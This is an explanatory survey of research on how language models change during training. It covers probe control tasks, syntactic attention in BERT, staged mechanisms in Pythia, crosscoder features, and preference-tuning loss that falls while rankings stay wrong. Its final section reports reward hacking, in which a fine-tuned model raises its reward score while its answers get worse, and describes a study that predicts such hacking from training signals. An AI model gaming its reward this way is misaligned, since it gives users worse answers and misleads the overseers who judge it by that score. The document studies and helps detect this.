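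### The ceiling in probing

Much of the evidence about what networks represent comes from probes, but a probe can score well even on a network that has learned nothing. In *Subspace Chronicles*, Müller-Eberstein, van der Goot and colleagues (2023) probed BERT models with random weights and got F1 scores above 60% on two tasks. One was identifying parts of speech, such as nouns and verbs, and the other was coreference, or whether two expressions refer to the same thing.

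An untrained network gives each word its own random but consistent starting activations. A probe can therefore memorise that *truck* is a noun, even though the network has learned nothing about nouns. If a probe scores 60% on the untrained network and 95% on the finished one, training may account for only 35 of those 95 points. Probes for two different properties may also both score near the top for reasons that have little to do with the network.

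In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a remedy called a control task, which gives every distinct word a random label. The word keeps its label wherever it appears, so *truck* might always belong to category 7. A network cannot learn such labels from ordinary text, so Hewitt and Liang attributed a probe's success on them to memorisation by the probe. They defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

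Suppose a large probe scores 97% on parts of speech and 92% on random labels, while a simpler one scores 96% and 70%. Their accuracies on the real task are almost equal, but their selectivity, the gap between the two scores, is 5 points for the large probe and 26 for the simpler one, so the simpler probe gives much better evidence about the network. Hewitt and Liang found that, on parts of speech, linear probes were more selective than probes with hidden layers at similar accuracy.

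*Probing via Prompting* (2022) disputes the assumption that success on random labels comes only from the probe. Its prompt-based method scored 74.48% on random labels, within 20 points of its score on real parts of speech. By Hewitt and Liang's measure, this gap made it the least selective method tested, although other results in the study suggested it was the most selective. One difficulty is that activations identify the word, which determines its random label, so they contain the information needed to predict that label.

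Researchers still use control tasks, and some design them around a specific shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether patching in an activation from a model's step-by-step reasoning will succeed. Activations from earlier positions succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by recognising the position. For the controls, the researchers shuffled the labels among activations at the same position. All 50 main probes beat these controls, by an average of 0.28 for one model and 0.26 for the other, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

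A near-perfect score can also be genuine. In *Refit the Probe* (2026), probes for parity (whether a count is odd or even) were at least 99.97% accurate, while the accuracy of control probes stayed within 0.2 percentage points of 50%.

Checking a probe against an untrained network requires only random weights. Intermediate checkpoints also show when the probe begins to detect a property during training. Müller-Eberstein and colleagues probed BERT models from five seeds for nine properties across two million training steps. They used the public MultiBERTs checkpoints, which start at step 20,000, and trained their own models to obtain 29 earlier checkpoints.

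Most scores rose steeply between steps 1,000 and 10,000, before the first public checkpoint. Scores for parts of speech and the topic of a text came within 10% of their final values by about step 10,000. Scores for coreference and grammatical links between words took until about step 100,000 to get that close, and scores for recognising names were still rising after that. These results show the order in which information became easy to extract, which could not have been learned from the finished models alone.

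Müller-Eberstein and colleagues also measured code length, following Voita and Titov. For parts of speech, code length kept improving after the probe's score had levelled off, so the score did not capture some later changes. On question answering, scores mostly stayed around the 50% expected from guessing, because a linear probe could not do the task. More checkpoints would not have removed this floor effect.

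### Syntactic attention in BERT

A probe's score shows only that information is present, no matter how closely researchers follow it. Chen and colleagues instead followed a structure inside BERT and then interfered with its development.

BERT learns by predicting missing words from the words on both sides. Its layers contain attention heads, which set how much each word's activation draws on the activations of other words. Some heads in the finished model specialise in grammatical relations. When BERT predicts *nests* in a sentence about a bird that builds ugly nests, one head may give most weight to *builds* and another to *ugly*. Chen and colleagues call this specialisation syntactic attention structure, and measured it by checking how often the strongest links in the best heads matched the grammatical links in annotated newspaper text.

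Earlier researchers had found these heads in finished models and shown that removing them did more damage than removing other heads. But when Chen and colleagues compared models trained with different seeds, those with more syntactic attention were not reliably more capable. Someone who looked only at these models could reasonably have suspected that the structure was a side effect of training.

They trained BERT with three seeds and located sudden changes with a formula. The onset of a change in a score *f* is the step *t* that maximises

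[*f*(*t* + Δ) − *f*(*t*)] − [*f*(*t*) − *f*(*t* − Δ)]

where Δ is a fixed number of steps. This is the point where the curve bends upward most sharply. If a score is 20, 21 and 35 at three evenly spaced checkpoints, the value for the middle one is 14 − 1 = 13.

In all three runs, the loss dropped steeply between about steps 20,000 and 30,000. Syntactic attention rose abruptly at the start of this drop and then levelled off. Accuracy on BLiMP, the minimal-pair test of grammar, began to rise sharply shortly afterward, while the loss was still falling. Chen and colleagues saw similar curves in the MultiBERTs. The changes were still sudden when they used continuous scores, so pass-or-fail scoring of the minimal pairs had not caused them.

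The order suggests that syntactic attention helps BERT learn grammar, but some third change could have caused both. To test this, Chen and colleagues added a term to the training loss:

loss = BERT's usual loss + λ × (attention between grammatically linked words)

A positive λ penalises syntactic attention and a negative one rewards it. The table gives averages over three seeds after 100,000 steps. The researchers fine-tuned each model on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks.

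| Syntactic attention during training | Loss | GLUE | BLiMP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 1.77 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Rewarded throughout | 2.39 | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| Penalised throughout | 2.02 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| Penalised for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 0.74 | 0.75 |

Penalising syntactic attention throughout training lowered BLiMP accuracy by seven points and removed the sudden rise in grammatical ability. General damage to the model is unlikely to explain this, because rewarding syntactic attention raised the loss and lowered GLUE scores more than penalising it did, but left BLiMP accuracy unchanged.

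Chen and colleagues conclude that syntactic attention is necessary for grammatical ability, which is a stronger claim than the results support. The penalised models still scored 67%, well above the 50% expected from guessing, and the researchers acknowledge that models eventually represent some of the grammar in other ways. The seven-point difference is only about twice its standard error. The penalty also applies when the model uses grammatically linked words for other purposes, so it may have removed more than the structure of interest.

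Surprisingly, models penalised for syntactic attention only during the first 3,000 steps developed it sooner and more strongly than unpenalised models, and reached a slightly lower loss. Chen and colleagues infer that syntactic attention competes with another useful strategy, which the penalised models picked up at around step 6,000. Models did worst when the penalty was lifted while they were learning this other strategy. When the penalty lasted long enough, syntactic attention never rose abruptly.

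The improvement was small, and the researchers had chosen 3,000 steps because it gave the best loss at step 100,000. With longer training, the advantage was no longer statistically significant. Someone who compared only fully trained models might have concluded that the early penalty made no difference.

Finding the order of the two onsets required comparing checkpoints. The harm from a permanent penalty is visible in a single late checkpoint from each run, but producing those models required new training runs. Removing the heads from a finished BERT would not have shown whether the model needed them to learn grammar, because a model that learned grammar with these heads might depend on them even if it could have learned without them.

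### Mechanisms that form in stages

Interventions are more informative when researchers repeat them at successive checkpoints. Arora and colleagues did this for two grammatical patterns in the one-billion-parameter Pythia model. The first was the use of *any* after a negative subject, as in *No athlete that loved the ministers has landed any*. If the sentence began with *The athlete*, *some* would be expected instead. The second was the gap that a question word leaves later in a sentence. After *My friend reported who the uncle forged the painting with the help of*, the model should not add *him*, although *him* would be correct if *that* replaced *who*.

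At each layer and position in the sentence, they swapped the activations along one direction between the two versions and measured the effect on the model's prediction of the next word. In the finished model, information about *no* moves to *that* in the early layers, to *has* in the middle layers and to *landed* in the later layers, where the model uses it to predict *any*.

The model developed this route in stages. At step 1,000, the information went directly from the start of the sentence to the main verb. The step through *has* appeared at step 2,000 and the one through *that* at step 3,000. For the question gap, an early version of the mechanism existed at step 2,000, but the main verb became part of it only after step 10,000.

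Arora and colleagues conclude that the mechanisms form in discrete stages rather than gradually. The order of the stages is well supported, and probing and distributed alignment search mostly identified the same positions as important. It is harder to establish that the changes are abrupt when checkpoints are 1,000 training steps apart, and the results come from a single run.

The finished model was enough to map the final route, but only earlier checkpoints could show that the model had first used a shorter route and added the intermediate steps later.

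Sometimes a network changes the rule it follows while its ordinary test score stays the same. This resembles grokking, in which a small network fits its training examples early but succeeds on new ones only much later. In *Grokking of Hierarchical Structure in Vanilla Transformers* (2023), Murty and colleagues looked for a grammatical version, which they call structural grokking. They trained transformers, the type of network that includes GPT-2 and BERT, on examples consistent with both a rule based on sentence structure and a simpler rule.

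In English, *The dog can bark* becomes the question *Can the dog bark?*, which fits both "move the first auxiliary verb" and "move the auxiliary of the main clause". For *The dog that has slept can bark*, only the second rule gives *Can the dog that has slept bark?* A test made up of sentences like the first cannot show which rule a network follows, because both rules give the right answer every time.

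The networks began to follow the structural rule only after their scores on ordinary examples had levelled off. Earlier researchers had concluded that transformers lack a preference for structural rules. *Sometimes I am a Tree* (2024) reports that Murty and colleagues attributed that conclusion to too little training. A researcher who ends training when the ordinary score levels off may therefore stop before the network learns the rule.

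Testing the final model on sentences where the rules give different answers would show which rule it follows, so the ceiling on ordinary examples is partly a problem of test design. Checkpoints show that the network followed the simpler rule first, and they show when it switched. *Sometimes I am a Tree* adds that the choice of rule also depends on the training data, so the architecture alone does not explain a late switch.

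### Following features across checkpoints

In all of these studies, the researchers chose in advance which structure to follow. Finding structures without choosing them first is harder, because the way a network encodes information keeps changing during training. A direction in the activations that represents plural nouns at one checkpoint may represent something else, or nothing, at another. Barez and colleagues note that, for the same reason, a probe fitted at one checkpoint works less well at others.

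Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, addressed this with a crosscoder, a separate network that describes many checkpoints with one shared list of features. For each word in a text, it combines the activations from all the checkpoints into a few active features:

*f* = σ(Σ *E*ₖ*a*ₖ + *b*)

Here *a*ₖ is the activation at checkpoint *k*, *E*ₖ is a table of weights for that checkpoint, *b* is a constant and σ is a function that leaves most features at zero. The crosscoder then uses the same features to reconstruct the activation at each checkpoint:

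*a*ₖ ≈ *D*ₖ*f* + *d*ₖ

Each column of *D*ₖ is one feature's direction at checkpoint *k*. Training penalises long columns, so a column shrinks almost to zero if its feature does not help at that checkpoint. Its length therefore measures how strongly the feature is present there.

Ge and colleagues applied this to 32 checkpoints of Pythia models with 160 million and 6.9 billion parameters. Some features existed in the random starting weights and later faded. Most others began to form around step 1,000, when the directions of existing features also changed sharply. Features that respond to the previous word mostly appeared between steps 1,000 and 5,000, and those that help continue repeated sequences mostly appeared between steps 10,000 and 100,000.

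More complex features tended to peak later, but the correlation was modest (0.31) and based on 100 features whose complexity a language model had rated. The timing around step 1,000 is approximate because few public checkpoints cover that period, which also falls within Pythia's learning-rate warm-up.

The crosscoder also showed how the 160-million-parameter model handled sentences such as *The teachers near the desk are*. Features for plural nouns appeared first, followed by features that mark the end of a phrase such as *near the desk*. The features that contributed most changed over time. Removing a few dozen features was enough to disrupt the model's performance, and keeping only a few dozen restored it.

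An explanation of how a model does a task at one checkpoint may be wrong for another checkpoint with a similar score. Studying only the finished model would reveal the features it uses at the end, but not the earlier features that those replaced.

A feature that is present may still contribute little to the model's predictions. Bernas, Chevalier and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Concepts Become Functionally Sufficient During Language-Model Training?*, measured how much of an activation a model needs. They split the activations into components at eight checkpoints of each of seven models, selected a small set of components for a given purpose, and fed the reduced activations back into the model. A set counts as functionally sufficient to the extent that it preserves what it was selected to preserve.

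Sets of components selected to reproduce the activations kept 73.0% of those available, counting partly retained components as fractions. Sets selected to preserve the model's predictions kept only 6.6% and lowered accuracy by 0.8 percentage points. These smaller sets reproduced the activations barely better than using the average for every activation would have. Most of the variation in activations therefore seems to matter little for the predictions tested, although the exact percentages depend on how strongly the selection method penalised large sets.

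That contrast is visible within a single checkpoint, including the last one. Comparing checkpoints also shows a trend, which differed between models. At later checkpoints, the reduced activations changed the predictions more in the Pythia models but less in EuroBERT-210M. Despite the question in their paper's title, Bernas and colleagues did not estimate when a concept first becomes sufficient or follow individual concepts across checkpoints.

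### When the loss misleads

Developers often fine-tune a finished language model on pairs of answers, expecting it to learn to give the answer people preferred a higher probability than the one they rejected. In her talk *Misleading Endpoints* (2024), Angelica Chen, who also led the BERT study, shows that this may not happen even when training appears to work. She summarises work that is also reported in a paper, *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024).

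The method in question is direct preference optimisation. Let *r* be the log probability of the preferred answer minus that of the rejected one, and let *r*₀ be the same difference before fine-tuning. The loss for the pair is

−ln σ(β(*r* − *r*₀))

where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^−*x*) and β is a constant. The model ranks the pair correctly if *r* is above zero, but the loss depends only on how far *r* has risen from its starting point. Suppose that β is 0.1 and that the model starts out strongly favouring the rejected answer, with *r*₀ = −20.

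| Point in training | *r* | Loss | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | −20 | 0.69 | Wrong |
| Half-way to a tie | −10 | 0.31 | Wrong |
| Tie | 0 | 0.13 | About to become correct |

The loss has more than halved by the second row, but the model still ranks the wrong answer higher. The loss has to fall by more than four-fifths before the ranking changes. If the model already ranks a pair correctly, any further rise in *r* lowers the loss without changing the ranking.

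This is largely what Chen found. The loss fell on most of the training data, but the share of wrongly ranked pairs dropped only from about 40% to about 37%, a net correction of about one wrong pair in 13, before the model began to overfit (improve on the training pairs at the expense of new ones). Developers usually stop training when overfitting begins, so most of the wrong rankings remain in the final model. In theory, a perfectly trained model would rank most pairs correctly, but actual preference-tuned models did not do much better than chance.

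Testing the finished model's rankings directly was enough to discover the failure without checkpoints, and comparing them with the original model's rankings would show how few pairs had changed. The formula explains why the loss can fall anyway. The intermediate checkpoints show that training did not correct many pairs and then lose them again, and that no earlier stopping point would have fixed most of the wrong rankings.

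Fine-tuning can also make a model's behaviour worse while its training score improves. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a model learns to produce answers that a second model, the reward model, scores highly. This can lead to reward hacking, in which the score rises while the answers become worse for the people using the model.

Barez and colleagues describe a 2026 study in which Abahana and colleagues compared successive checkpoints to look for reward hacking. They distinguished reward hacking from collapse, in which the reward and the quality of the answers both fall, and from two other kinds of failure. The comparison located failures that averages over checkpoints missed.

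Abahana and colleagues also tried to predict reward hacking from measurements taken during training, including the reward model's uncertainty, the variety of the answers and how far the model had drifted from its starting point. Their predictor had an AUC of 0.82, meaning that 82% of the time it gave a higher risk to a case that led to reward hacking than to one that did not.

A test of the finished model could reveal reward hacking that lasted until the end of training, if it measured the quality of the answers separately from the reward. It could not show when the problem began, and the result would come too late for developers to change the training. Barez and colleagues caution that nearly all evidence linking internal changes to later behaviour comes from studying completed runs, and that these changes need to be tested as warning signs on runs whose outcome is still unknown.
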